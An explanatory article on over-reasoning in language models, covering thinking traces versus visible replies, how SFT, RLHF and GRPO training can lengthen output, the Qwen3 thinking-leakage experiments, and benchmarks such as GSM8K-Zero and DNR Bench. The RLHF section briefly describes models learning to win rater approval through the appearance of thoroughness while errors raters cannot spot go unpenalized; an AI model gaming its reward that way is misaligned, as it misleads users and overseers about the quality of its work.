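# Over-reasoning in language models and its effect on the length and quality of conversational replies

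## Thinking text, visible replies and what over-reasoning means

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. Each new token depends on everything before it. A reasoning model is a language model with extra training to write out step-by-step working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's o1 made reasoning models widely known in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 gave researchers an open one to study in early 2025, and the leading chat products of late 2026 run on them. The working helps most on mathematics, programming and long technical tasks, where a first attempt is often wrong.

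Over-reasoning means reasoning or elaborating beyond what the request needs. A thank-you, a quick question or a request for a bit of advice often needs only a sentence or two in reply. Over-reasoning can occur in the thinking text, the visible reply, or both. Most research measures the thinking text, usually on mathematics problems. Claims about reply length need separate evidence, because a model can think for far too long and still reply briefly.

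### One request, from prompt to reply

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a 9:40 train, mentions a twenty-minute walk to the station, and then types "thanks, what time should I leave?" The software combines this message with the earlier conversation and any standing instructions from the developer, and passes the whole text to the model as its prompt. The model first writes a thinking trace, in which it might restate the question, subtract twenty minutes from 9:40, add a margin for finding the platform, bring up luggage, and repeat the subtraction. It then produces an end-of-thinking marker, a special token that separates the trace from the reply. The reply might be "Leave by about 9:10, that gives you ten minutes at the station."

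*Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of models in the style of DeepSeek-R1, divides a model's output for an input *x* into a reasoning process *c*, made up of steps *c*₁ to *c*ₜ, and a final answer *y*. The model draws a reasoning trace from *p*(*c* | *x*) and then a reply from *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*). Because the reply depends on the trace, a rambling trace could well produce a rambling reply. It could equally produce a short one, since this formulation sets no relation between the lengths of *c* and *y*.

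The thinking text can be much longer than the visible reply. In a sample usage record from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, 312 of a response's 348 output tokens are thinking. That leaves roughly 36 for the reply, about a tenth of the total. If a study reports only total tokens, its figures therefore mostly reflect the length of the thinking text.

Users seldom see the full trace. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Developers can get at most a summary written by a different model, and recent models return an empty field by default. OpenAI also hides reasoning tokens, and both companies charge for them as output. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, Google returns only the final output by default and offers thought summaries as an option. The trace does not always come first, because some OpenAI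 models can write visible text before and between stretches of thinking.

### What the training rewards

Developers first train a model to predict text from a very large collection of documents. They then shape how it behaves in conversation and how it reasons, mostly through three methods.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses. Developers collect prompts with an example answer for each and raise the probability the model assigns to every successive token in that answer. This training gives no credit for an equally good reply in different words, and it cannot detect when an example is twice as long as necessary, so the model also learns the examples' habits of length. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models*, suspected a similar effect, in which examples with worked solutions teach a model to calculate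 whenever a question merely looks mathematical.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict those picks, then train the chat model to produce responses that score well. This rewards whatever influences the raters, which includes helpfulness and tone but also layout and the appearance of thoroughness. Errors that raters can't spot go unpenalized. Unnecessary paragraphs may well go unpenalized too, because a rater who judges a reply once has less reason to mind its length than a user who must read it and continue the conversation.

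Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human preference with a program that checks the final answer, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against tests. Yue and colleagues report that R1-style models are usually rewarded for accuracy and format. The common algorithm, GRPO, scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. In plain RLVR, a correct answer earns the same reward after fifty tokens of working or fifty thousand, and courtesy, readability and the length of the reply don't affect it. Plain RLVR also gives the model no practice at questions whose answer is something like "leave by about 9:10", because the right margin depends on how much the user minds rushing for a train, which a program can't easily check.

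Developers usually train commercial models with both SFT and reinforcement learning. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* that the makers of DeepSeek-R1 found reinforcement learning alone slow and prone to unstructured output and mixed languages. A first round of SFT fixed those faults, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning became the dominant recipe. Combining the two makes it hard to tell why a reply is too long. If a reasoning model answers the train question with four paragraphs, the cause might be RLVR, the examples in the SFT round, or a reward model that gives detailed replies higher scores.

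### What the user sees and what only costs time

A long trace before a short reply takes time and costs money. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) measures this overhead in processor time, delay and energy, and reports that users of reasoning models routinely wait tens of seconds for the first token of an answer. That wait hardly matters for a hard proof, but it is a fault in the conversation when someone about to go out asks when to leave, even if the reply is perfect. A hidden trace can also damage the reply directly. OpenAI warns developers that the trace may use up the whole output limit, in which case the user gets no visible answer and the developer is still billed.

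A long reply takes attention to read and may hide the one fact the person wanted. It also stays in the conversation, so both sides have to deal with it in later turns. It can follow a long reasoning trace, a short one or none at all.

Reasoning that belongs in the trace can also appear in the visible reply, particularly when a developer turns thinking off. Google Cloud notes that Gemini 2.5 Flash with a thinking budget of zero returns no thought content, yet "reasoning-style text might still be present" in its output. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 with thinking off can occasionally put internal tags into its visible text. Such leaks complicate any comparison of a model with and without thinking. If the reply gets longer when thinking is off, part of the added length may be reasoning that would otherwise have been in the trace.

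### "Over-reasoning" and "overthinking"

The word "over-reasoning" appears to have entered this literature in the title of a January 2024 paper by Chiang and Lee, before the first reasoning models reached the public. They tested seven chat models, including GPT-4, Claude-2 and Llama-2, all trained with RLHF. None of these wrote a hidden trace, so the over-reasoning was in the reply itself. Chiang and Lee call output redundant if it contains anything that an accurate answer does not require. To measure this, they used arithmetic stories in which the question already states the answer, and marked a reply as redundant if it contained a mathematical operator such as × or =. The test is crude, since it misses replies padded with idle prose, but it was enough to show that visible over-elaboration existed before reasoning models, though training for reasoning may have made it worse or better.

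A year later, *DNR Bench* (Hashemi, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2025) used "over-reasoning" differently, to mean a model's failure to recognise that a minimal response, or none, would be best. That definition would suit conversation well, but the paper's token counts include the reasoning as well as the response wherever the reasoning is available, so a high count can come from a long trace, a long reply or both.

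"Overthinking" is the more common term, and it nearly always refers to the trace. Both surveys cite an early paper by Xingyu Chen and colleagues, *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (December 2024). Yue and colleagues define overthinking as a tendency toward unnecessarily long, redundant or complex reasoning paths. They describe two typical forms: detailed reasoning on trivial questions, and loops of self-doubt in which a model keeps rechecking a result it already has. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) focuses more narrowly on harm, examining how reasoning beyond the minimum a question needs affects correctness.

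Hu and colleagues report that many studies find an inverted U, in which accuracy rises as the trace gets longer, peaks and then falls. They add that wrong answers often come with longer traces than right ones. Some of this may reflect difficulty, because hard questions lead to both longer traces and more mistakes. The inverted U relates the length of *c* to whether *y* is right. On a mathematics benchmark, the grader typically extracts the final number and ignores the length of the surrounding text, so the curve doesn't show whether people would find the reply too long.

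One branch of the research on overthinking does come close to everyday conversation. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) distinguishes two cases. In the ordinary case, a model reasons far more than a well-defined question needs, for little benefit. In the other, the question lacks information that any solution would require, and reasoning models give much longer responses than they do to well-defined questions. People often leave out such information in conversation. For example, "what time should I leave?" is missing a premise without the earlier messages about the train, and the best response is to ask where the person is going.

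### What a conversation asks of a reply

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of appropriate length in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). He held that people interpret one another on the assumption that both are cooperating, and he listed maxims that a cooperative speaker follows. Under the maxim of quantity, a speaker should give as much information as the current purposes of the exchange require, and no more. For the train question, "In the morning" is too little information, while a table of departure times for three walking speeds is too much.

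Grice had doubts about the second half, since someone who says too much might only be wasting time. But he also noted that surplus information can raise side issues, and that hearers may assume it has a point. Chiang and Lee have the same worry about chat models, where a long worked answer to an easy question may lead users to believe that the question was hard.

The standard depends on purpose, so no word count can express it. Below, excess length means the part of a reply beyond the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. Mentioning the ten minutes at the station in the example above is probably not excess, because it lets the user judge whether the margin is right, though someone who makes the trip every day might disagree.

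A good reply also needs more than the right length. It should be relevant, which Grice treats under a separate maxim, and its tone should suit a message that opened with "thanks". It should also leave room for the other speaker. If a short answer states its assumption, the user can say "I'm cycling, actually" and get a better one. Covering walking, cycling and taxis in advance makes the answer long and leaves the user less to contribute, and most of it will turn out to be useless.

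### How the leading models offer thinking in late 2026

Ordinary users see thinking presented as a choice of speed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a slider that runs from Instant through Medium, High and Extra High to Pro, with the higher settings limited to more expensive plans. Users on the free plan can select Think for harder questions. Business workspaces also have a setting that controls whether ChatGPT adds thinking automatically when Instant is selected.

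Developers who build on the models set an effort level instead. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five, from low to max. Most Claude models start at high, though Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 start at medium. Within a level, thinking is adaptive, so an easy request may get no trace, and this is more likely at lower levels. OpenAI's scale is similar, with an extra setting of "none" on some models. With Gemini 3, Google moved from a token budget to a simpler parameter that sets the maximum depth of thinking (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025, *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*). OpenAI lists chat assistants among the uses for low effort, and Anthropic suggests low for chat on Haiku 5.5 and medium or low on Sonnet 5.5. Their reasons are mainly speed and cost, so this advice is weak evidence that more thinking would make the replies worse.

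Anthropic generally describes effort as affecting every output token, including visible text, but its notes on particular models differ. On Claude Fable 5.2, effort "barely changes how long the model's replies are", and on Opus 5 it controls the volume of thinking but does not reliably shorten replies. Developers who want shorter replies should ask for them in the prompt. OpenAI also separates reasoning from reply length in GPT-5, with one parameter for reasoning effort and another, called verbosity, for the level of detail in the answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* also warns that GPT-6 Astra tends toward detailed, formatted responses, but does not link this to the model's reasoning.

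These notes are good evidence that the trace and the reply can vary separately, since the companies have a strong incentive to tell customers which control works. But the notes include no figures, and they describe a setting on a finished model. A model whose replies are equally long at every effort level could still have learned to write replies of that length during its reasoning training.

It has become harder for outside researchers to compare the most capable models' replies with and without thinking. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 reject requests to turn thinking off, and GPT-6.2 Astra rejects an effort setting of "none". Researchers have to use smaller models that still allow thinking to be turned off, such as Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, or older and openly available models.

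## Why training for reasoning makes models write more

DeepSeek built R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, and its responses kept getting longer during training. Part of that growth may come from how the training objective is calculated, although researchers often read it as a sign of new skills, such as stopping to check a step.

This kind of training can produce long chat replies only if it lengthens the model's answers to mathematics problems, some of the added text appears in the visible reply, and the tendency to write more carries over from mathematics to ordinary messages. The evidence is good for longer mathematics answers, decent for growth in the visible text, and weak for the carry-over to chat.

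### How GRPO weighs long and short answers

Let *o*₁ to *o*_G be the *G* responses that GRPO samples for one question, each with a reward *R*, say 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage of a response is its reward relative to the group's:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean(*R*)) / std(*R*)

Training then changes the model so as to increase this quantity, averaged over questions:

*J* = (1/*G*) Σᵢ (1/|*o*ᵢ|) Σₜ min[ ρᵢₜ *A*ᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*ᵢ ]

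Here |*o*ᵢ| is the number of tokens in response *i*. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability the updated model gives token *t* of that response, divided by the probability before the update. Increasing *J* makes the tokens of better-than-average responses more likely and the tokens of worse-than-average ones less likely. The clip limits how much changing a token's probability in a single update can increase *J*.

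The term 1/|*o*ᵢ| divides each response's advantage by its length in tokens. Suppose half the responses in a group are right, so that each right one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one an advantage of −1. A wrong answer of 100 tokens then takes a penalty of 0.01 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens takes only 0.001. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this teaches the model to prefer long answers when it is going to be wrong. When answers are right, the term favors short ones, because a 100-token answer earns 0.01 per token and a 1,000-token answer only 0.001.

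It is not obvious which of these effects is stronger. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the two would cancel if length had nothing to do with correctness. The division shrinks the update on long answers, whether it is a reward or a penalty. If the long answers in a batch are mostly wrong, this weakens their penalty, so answers stay long when they should have become shorter. The division slows growth in length if the long answers are more often right.

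Liu and colleagues tested their explanation by removing the division by length. They also removed the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that are almost always or almost never solved. They compared this version, Dr. GRPO, with ordinary GRPO by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition-style mathematics problems. Responses grew under both methods while the reward was rising, but only ordinary GRPO kept lengthening them after the reward gains slowed. The Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers on five mathematics benchmarks were also much shorter. So the division by length explains some of the growth, particularly the useless part, but not all of it.

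Popular open-source implementations of PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO descends, had the same fault. PPO's published objective doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues checked five of these implementations and found that all of them did. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining code, where the division is harmless because every text fills a window of fixed size. Earlier reports that length also grew under PPO were therefore weaker evidence of a general tendency than they seemed.

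*RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives the same account of the bias and tests it with a simpler training method. A model that learned from both right and wrong responses wrote longer outputs than one that learned from right responses alone. This fits the idea that weak penalties for wrong answers cause some of the growth in length.

Removing a length bias can also make responses longer. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) compares GRPO with GSPO, a variant with its own length bias. The runs differ only in the loss function, but response length changes differently over training. GSPO's bias mainly pushes correct answers to be shorter. Multiplying each response's loss by its length cancels that bias, and responses then grow considerably faster while reasoning scores improve. This would be expected if the long answers in those runs were often correct.

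### Training Qwen3 with thinking turned off

The most detailed study of the growth is *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026). It used Qwen3, a family of open models with a thinking mode that users can switch on or off. When thinking is off, the software adds a few tokens to the prompt that form an empty, closed thinking block, and the model goes straight to its answer. Everything the model writes is therefore part of the visible reply, which makes the experiment unusually useful for studying replies.

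The team used GRPO to train three sizes of the model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, sampling five responses to each. The reward depended only on the final answer. They then tested the models on 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Thinking was off during both training and testing.

The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.43, and its average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. Reflection words, the team's name for expressions such as "wait", "hmm" and "let me check", rose from 1.3 to 13.0 per response. The smaller models showed the same trends.

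| Qwen3 model, thinking off | Tokens per response, before and after training | Reflection words, before and after | Think win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 2,700 → 7,200 | 1.3 → 13.0 | 94% |
| 4B | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 86% |
| 1.7B | 2,500 → 4,700 | 1.2 → 3.3 | 84% |

With thinking on, the original models wrote 16,000 to 18,000 tokens per problem, with 120 to 130 reflection words, and the 8B model scored 0.74. The trained model had thus moved partway toward a style of writing it already had. Zhu and colleagues call this thinking leakage, and argue that it produced most of the gain in accuracy, with little coming from new problem-solving skill.

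The think win rate in the table measures how much a model's responses resemble thinking text, not how good they are. The original model computes the log-probability of each response twice, first after a prompt that opens a thinking block and then after the prompt with the empty block. The response's score is the first log-probability minus the second, averaged per token, so a high score means the text is more likely as thinking than as a reply. The win rate is the chance that a response from the trained model scores higher than one the original model wrote with thinking off. It is 50% by construction before training, and genuine thinking text gets 100%.

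A model could learn new methods that only read like its old thinking, so resemblance alone could not show where the accuracy came from. The team therefore intervened on the model itself.

#### Exaggerating what training did

The researchers multiplied the change that training had made to a model's weights by a factor *c* and added the result to the original weights, with no further training, to see the effect of moving further in the same direction. At *c* = 3, the 8B model reached an accuracy of 0.72 and wrote about 19,000 tokens per response, close to its thinking-mode figures. No setting raised its accuracy above the 0.74 it had scored with thinking on. At *c* = 5, it used 465 reflection words per response and finished only a third of its answers before reaching the token limit.

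The exaggerated models also began to write the marker that closes a thinking block, although no block was open and the reward did not depend on the marker. The original model never did this in 1,260 responses with thinking off. The marker appeared in 6% of responses at *c* = 1.5 and in 51% at *c* = 3. On average it came about nine-tenths of the way through the response, the same position as in ordinary thinking mode, and the text after it usually opened like a normal final answer. In effect, these responses contained a full thinking trace followed by a reply, both in the space meant for the reply.

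That is hard to explain if the model had simply learned better mathematics. But the test was exploratory. The researchers chose the scaling factors using the same 90 problems on which they reported results, and the exaggerated weights are well outside anything training produced.

#### Swapping activations

The next experiment used the trained 8B model as it was. Working only with the original model and training prompts, the researchers found the eight directions in each layer's activations that best separate thinking on from thinking off. While the trained model wrote its answers, they replaced only the part of its activations along those directions with the values the original model produced on the same tokens.

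The swap lowered accuracy from 0.411 to 0.244. The original model scored 0.189, so the swap removed 75% of the accuracy gain from training. It also reduced average length from 7,000 to 4,200 tokens, removing about two-thirds of the length that training had added. Swapping eight directions chosen for their large general variation removed 22% of the accuracy gain, and swapping eight random directions removed none. Moving the trained model's values into the original model transferred half of the gain.

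The team chose the number of directions and the main comparison before seeing any AIME results, which makes the finding more credible. The 75% is still a rough estimate because it is based on only two answers to each of 90 problems. The model got 74 answers right before the swap and 44 after, compared with 34 for the original model.

Only a few attention heads, the components that let a model use information from earlier tokens, attend much to the empty thinking block. In a further test, the researchers blocked this attention in the 5% of heads where it was strongest, and the original 8B model's activations moved most of the way to thinking mode. These heads included the ones that carried most of the change from training. Training seems to have weakened the signal that makes the model skip its thinking.

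However, more reflection is not sufficient for more accuracy. When the researchers steered the original model along a single thinking direction until it used about as many reflection words as the trained one, it scored only 0.29 and achieved less than half of the trained model's gain.

#### Why the reward favours thinking-like answers

A program that checks final answers doesn't directly reward words like "wait". To see how it could still encourage such writing, Zhu and colleagues sampled 20 responses from the original 8B model for each of 256 training questions and scored them for resemblance to thinking text. Among responses to the same question, the correct ones scored higher by an average of 3 percentile points. This difference is small, but GRPO uses such differences to update the model at every training step.

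The team then took one trial training step and found that the model's activations moved slightly toward thinking mode. When they shuffled the advantages within each group, so that right and wrong answers no longer got their proper signs, the activations moved slightly the other way. Reinforcing every response equally had almost no effect. So the shift toward thinking mode comes from rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones, at least at the start of training, which is all a single step can test.

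Google Cloud warns of a similar symptom in Gemini, where reasoning-style text can remain in a reply even with the thinking budget set to zero. Thinking leakage is a plausible cause, but nobody outside Google can run these tests on Gemini.

### Growth without division by length

Zhu and colleagues used GRPO with token-mean loss instead of the objective set out above. Token-mean loss adds up the contributions of all the tokens in a batch and divides once by the total number of tokens. With an advantage of −1, each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets the same penalty as each token in a wrong answer of 100. Although this removes the lower per-token penalty for long wrong answers, the 8B model's responses still grew to more than two and a half times their original length.

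Dividing each response's loss by its length is therefore not necessary for responses to grow longer. It may still add to growth in runs that use it, and the Dr. GRPO comparison is good evidence that it does. The two studies agree more than they seem to, because length also rose along with reward under Dr. GRPO. The division mainly adds to the growth that doesn't come with better answers. Token-mean loss might have encouraged the growth in Qwen3. If the right answers tended to be longer as well as more thinking-like, token-mean loss reinforced them without weakening the reinforcement for length. The team ran no comparison with the division, so this is a guess.

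*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, blames token-mean loss for the length bias and recommends dividing by length, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues advise. The guide is right that a long answer has more influence on the update under token-mean loss. But it also describes the penalty for a long wrong answer being spread thinly across its tokens, which happens under the division it recommends. Someone who wants shorter answers would do better to check which answers in the batch are long and whether they are right before changing the loss.

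Training doesn't always make responses longer, either. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO made a model's responses shrink almost to nothing, apparently because terse answers earned the reward just as well. Length also depends heavily on chance. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports five models trained with the same GRPO recipe but different random seeds for the data, and their average answers ranged from 652 to 2,264 tokens. A length curve from a single run is therefore weak evidence. The Qwen3 result comes from one run per model size, though length changed in the same direction at all three sizes.

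The link from RLVR to longer output is well supported on hard mathematics, provided that longer working helps the model find the answer. The Qwen3 study also shows that the added text appears in the visible reply when thinking is off. The extra length is not clearly excessive, because accuracy rose by a factor of two and a half and a competition problem may need the space. Zhu and colleagues did not measure conversational replies, so we don't know whether the trained model would also use 7,000 tokens and a dozen instances of "wait" to answer a question like "what time should I leave?"

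### Long working in the examples

Models can also learn to put thinking text in their replies by copying it, not only through reinforcement learning. Mistral, a French AI company, saw this happen with Ministral 3, its family of small open models. *Ministral 3* (Alexander Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to make the Instruct models, the versions meant for general chat, reason more by mixing varying proportions of long reasoning traces into the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data, together with special system prompts.

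Scores on science and mathematics benchmarks rose with the share of long traces, but so did "excessive reflection, internal monologues and backtracking behavior", which the team judged unnatural in a general chat model. In their example, a reply opens with "Okay, let's try to solve this problem step by step", reaches an answer, and then starts again with "Wait, but let's check another way".

This is the closest any of these sources comes to showing that reasoning training spoils a chat model's replies, but it is an observation with only one example, a competition problem about number bases, where some visible working is welcome. The team doesn't report how often the monologue appeared, or give a case where a greeting or a request for advice set it off. The observation is credible because Mistral wanted the higher scores and still called the side effect undesirable.

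*Ministral 3* reports that Mistral's Instruct models and Alibaba's Qwen3 use different numbers of tokens on a hard science benchmark. It suggests this is probably because Qwen3 went through reinforcement learning for reasoning before its general training. That is a reasonable guess, but the two model families differ in many other ways. When Mistral trained its smallest reasoning model on example traces in the ordinary way, the model became wordy and repetitive and sometimes never stopped. Training it to match the token probabilities of a larger reasoning model reduced the problem.

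The separate Reasoning models lagged in general conversation, even though their example traces had included ordinary dialogue and a later stage of reinforcement learning had graded them on chat. *Ministral 3* calls this a common pattern among reasoning models. To fix it, Mistral added a final round of preference training, in which a reward model compared pairs of responses with the thinking text removed, so only the visible reply affected the result. Scores on chat benchmarks rose substantially for the 14B and 8B models. The 3B model showed no significant gain on public benchmarks but did better in Mistral's own human evaluations. The paper doesn't report whether the weaker replies were too long, so the problem could have been tone or relevance instead.

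Training on short examples makes models write less. DatologyAI, a company that selects training data, trained small models that answer questions about images on concise, correct examples. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that its 4B model averages about 30 tokens per response, compared with 1,284 for Qwen3.5-4B, a model that reasons at length, and that their accuracies are about one percentage point apart. The two models differ in more than their data, but the company also trained models on the standard, uncurated examples with everything else the same, and those were less accurate and used more compute per correct answer. The questions were benchmark items with short answers, which suits brevity, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to advice or explanation.

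### Output length across released models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has measured the output length of models from many companies. According to its 2025 figures, cited in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, average output on benchmark questions grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year for models without reasoning training and about 5 a year for reasoning models. Reasoning models wrote about 8 times as many tokens as the others.

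Data from Epoch AI show roughly how much ordinary chat models write. Claude 2, from July 2023, averaged 200 tokens per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Tülu 3 70B, an open model from November 2024, averaged 619. On difficult competition mathematics, the two models averaged 364 and 971 tokens, respectively.

The output of models with no reasoning training grew by a factor of 2.2 each year, so reasoning training can't be the whole reason that answers got longer. Developers may have put more worked solutions into their training examples, and reward models that give long responses higher scores probably contributed.

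These figures are weak evidence about conversation. They come from benchmark questions, as Epoch AI notes in its headline, "LLM responses to benchmark questions are getting longer over time". The figure of 8 times also almost certainly includes thinking tokens, so it tells us little about visible replies.

### From mathematics to ordinary requests

Responses can also grow longer under reinforcement learning outside mathematics. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a language model checks the answers in place of a fixed program, and the trained models answer legal and financial questions in prose. Average responses grew from about 1,900 tokens on the legal questions and 2,400 on the financial ones to about 4,900, just under the limit of 5,000. By the end of training, the limit was cutting off between 35% and 96% of responses, depending on the run. Stopping mid-sentence makes a reply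 worse, whatever one thinks of long answers. But these models trained on professional questions, so the result doesn't show that training on mathematics makes chat replies longer.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, come much closer to testing that. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with no chat training, on 5,000 mathematics problems, with a program checking its answers. They then measured its replies to open-ended requests. They repeated the experiment with checkable questions from a wider range of subjects. Each token counted equally in the loss, as in the Qwen3 experiment with thinking off.

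On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 everyday instructions, the median reply fell from 668 tokens before training to between 434 and 440 after it. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 more demanding requests, the median rose from 613 to 734 tokens for the model trained on mathematics, but the mean fell from 1,444 to 861. The untrained model had a higher mean because it often failed to stop. A quarter of its Arena-Hard replies reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, compared with 3% after training.

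The model's win rate against an older GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, as scored by a model judge, also rose from 26.5% to 64.2%. The model started as a raw text predictor, so much of that gain must come from learning to answer the question and stop. The same model trained on chat requests with a preference reward won 79.4% of comparisons and wrote longer replies.

This is only weak evidence against the idea that mathematics training makes chat replies long, because the training hardly changed the length of the model's mathematics answers either. On a standard set of 500 problems, the median answer was 466 tokens before training and between 433 and 557 tokens for every version Yin and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. The model hadn't learned to write longer mathematics answers, so there was no such habit to carry over to conversation.

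The 4B model in Zhu and colleagues' experiment doubled the length of its responses, unlike the base model. This contrast may reflect thinking leakage, since the 4B model already had a trained thinking mode and the base model did not. But the experiments also differed in other ways. Yin and colleagues capped training responses at 3,072 tokens, compared with 16,000 for the 4B Qwen3 model, and measured length on easier problems.

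A fairly inexpensive experiment would settle the matter. Researchers would take a finished chat model with a thinking mode, train it on mathematics with thinking off until its answers there doubled in length, and then send it thank-yous, quick questions and requests for advice. If its replies to these messages also grew longer, and readers found the extra text useless, that would show that mathematics training leads to needlessly long chat replies in at least one model.

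## Questions that need only a few words

GSM8K-Zero, DNR Bench and YapBench all test finished models on prompts for which a very short answer is right. GSM8K-Zero checks whether the reply contains calculations, DNR Bench measures the combined length of the thinking trace and the reply, and YapBench measures the length of the reply alone. No one has yet tested whether mathematics training makes a model reply at length to a message such as a thank-you.

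### Calculations nobody asked for

Chiang and Lee built GSM8K-Zero in 2024 from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. They deleted the question at the end of each problem, picked a number given in the remaining text, and had ChatGPT write a new question with that number as its answer. They then threw out every question that GPT-4 got wrong, which left 2,978 of 3,500. In one problem, a sea monster eats a ship every hundred years and has eaten 847 people over three hundred years. The new question was how many people it had eaten in that time. ChatGPT summed a geometric series and answered approximately 2 × 10⁹⁰.

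The Llama-2 chat models put calculations into 80% to 89% of their replies, Claude-2 into 75%, ChatGPT into 47% and GPT-4 into 12%. Replies with calculations were also wrong more often. ChatGPT was right 97% of the time without calculations and 61% of the time with them. For the largest Llama-2 model, the figures were 88% and 46%.

Faulty questions may explain some of that difference. Chiang and Lee checked 250 questions by hand and estimated that about 15% of the set was invalid. A faulty question could both lead a model to calculate and make its reply look wrong. Such questions might account for most of the errors by ChatGPT, which got 20% of its answers wrong, but not for most of those by the Llama-2 models, which got between 45% and 60% wrong.

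A second experiment gives better evidence of harm. Chiang and Lee told the models that they could leave out the steps if the question was simple enough. The smallest Llama-2 model then calculated in 33% of its replies instead of 89%, and its accuracy rose from 41% to 68%. Claude-2 calculated in 41% of its replies instead of 75%, but its accuracy stayed at 88%. So the extra calculation made the weaker model's answers worse, while it mostly just made Claude-2's longer.

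Calculations written after the answer can't change it, but they can waste the reader's time. PaLM, an older Google model, often gave the number first and calculated afterwards, which is apparently why it was equally accurate with and without calculations.

These were all ordinary chat models, and Chiang and Lee suspected that training with reward models that scored long answers higher had caused this behavior.

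### Trick questions and long traces

DNR Bench, short for "Don't Reason Bench", tests reasoning models directly. Hashemi and colleagues released it in 2025, and a fuller version appeared at AAAI, an AI conference, in 2026. Its 150 prompts fall into five categories:

- Imaginary reference: the prompt mentions something that isn't there, such as "the snippet above" when it contains no code.
- Indifferent: a long technical preamble leads to an unrelated final question, for example "how's everything going on your end?"
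- Math: the numbers contradict each other. In one recipe, the frosting and glaze share 80 mL of milk equally, yet the frosting uses 70 mL.
- Redundant: the question is so convoluted or repetitive that the right response is to point out that it needs no answer.
- Unanswerable: the prompt gives plenty of detail about a child's concert stall and then asks for the color of the stage curtains.

Hashemi and colleagues wrote the seed prompts by hand to trigger wrong or excessive reasoning, and tested them on several models to see where the models failed. GPT-4o then wrote more prompts like them. The benchmark therefore shows how badly models can handle a short exchange, but it doesn't measure how often they do so in ordinary conversation.

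The comparison model was GPT-4o, which has no special training for reasoning. Each model answered the prompts alone, then answered them again with an instruction to say so if a question was unanswerable or unsolvable, or did not ask for anything. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the responses. The table shows the percentage of responses judged correct within 1,000 tokens, a limit that appears to include the thinking trace.

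| Category | GPT-4o, bare → instructed | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary reference | 72 → 96 | 96 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 12 |
| Indifferent | 84 → 8 | 80 → 4 | 4 → 4 | 8 → 0 |
| Math | 16 → 68 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 76 | 0 → 0 |
| Redundant | 100 → 100 | 40 → 100 | 0 → 76 | 0 → 4 |
| Unanswerable | 42 → 98 | 12 → 82 | 0 → 20 | 0 → 2 |

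On the bare prompts, GPT-4o gave 89 right answers out of 150, Claude gave 60, o3-mini gave 2 and R1 gave 1.

The scores near zero mostly reflect the token limit, not a collapse in quality. With the instructions and no limit, R1 and o3-mini did better on average than GPT-4o. They could often give the right response, but only after thinking for a long time. That delay is a problem for someone waiting for a reply, though a different one from a wrong or bloated answer.

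The paper's best-known figure, that reasoning models use up to 70 times more tokens than necessary, also needs careful interpretation. It is the number of tokens a model produced, including its reasoning trace, divided by the number GPT-4o produced, so readers can infer almost nothing from it about the visible reply. GPT-4o's answers can also be longer than necessary. It used 300 tokens on the stage curtains prompt, whereas the engineers and researchers who tried a sample of the prompts answered in ten words or fewer about 60% of the time.

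In one of the worst traces, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning quickly noticed the contradiction in the milk recipe, then wrote more than 29,000 tokens trying to make sense of it. With the instructions, it answered correctly within 2,760 tokens. In another, a smaller related model repeated one passage about the curtains 120 times.

#### More thinking and more mistakes

Hashemi and colleagues also report that accuracy falls as responses get longer, but their later tests suggest that the extra thinking doesn't cause the mistakes. They tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, and it got 61 prompts right at high effort, 56 at medium and 58 at low. If long thinking were spoiling the answers, low effort should have helped. The model did well on missing references and small talk but badly on contradictory and unanswerable questions at every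 setting. Perhaps training on problems that always have a solution had taught it to keep looking for one.

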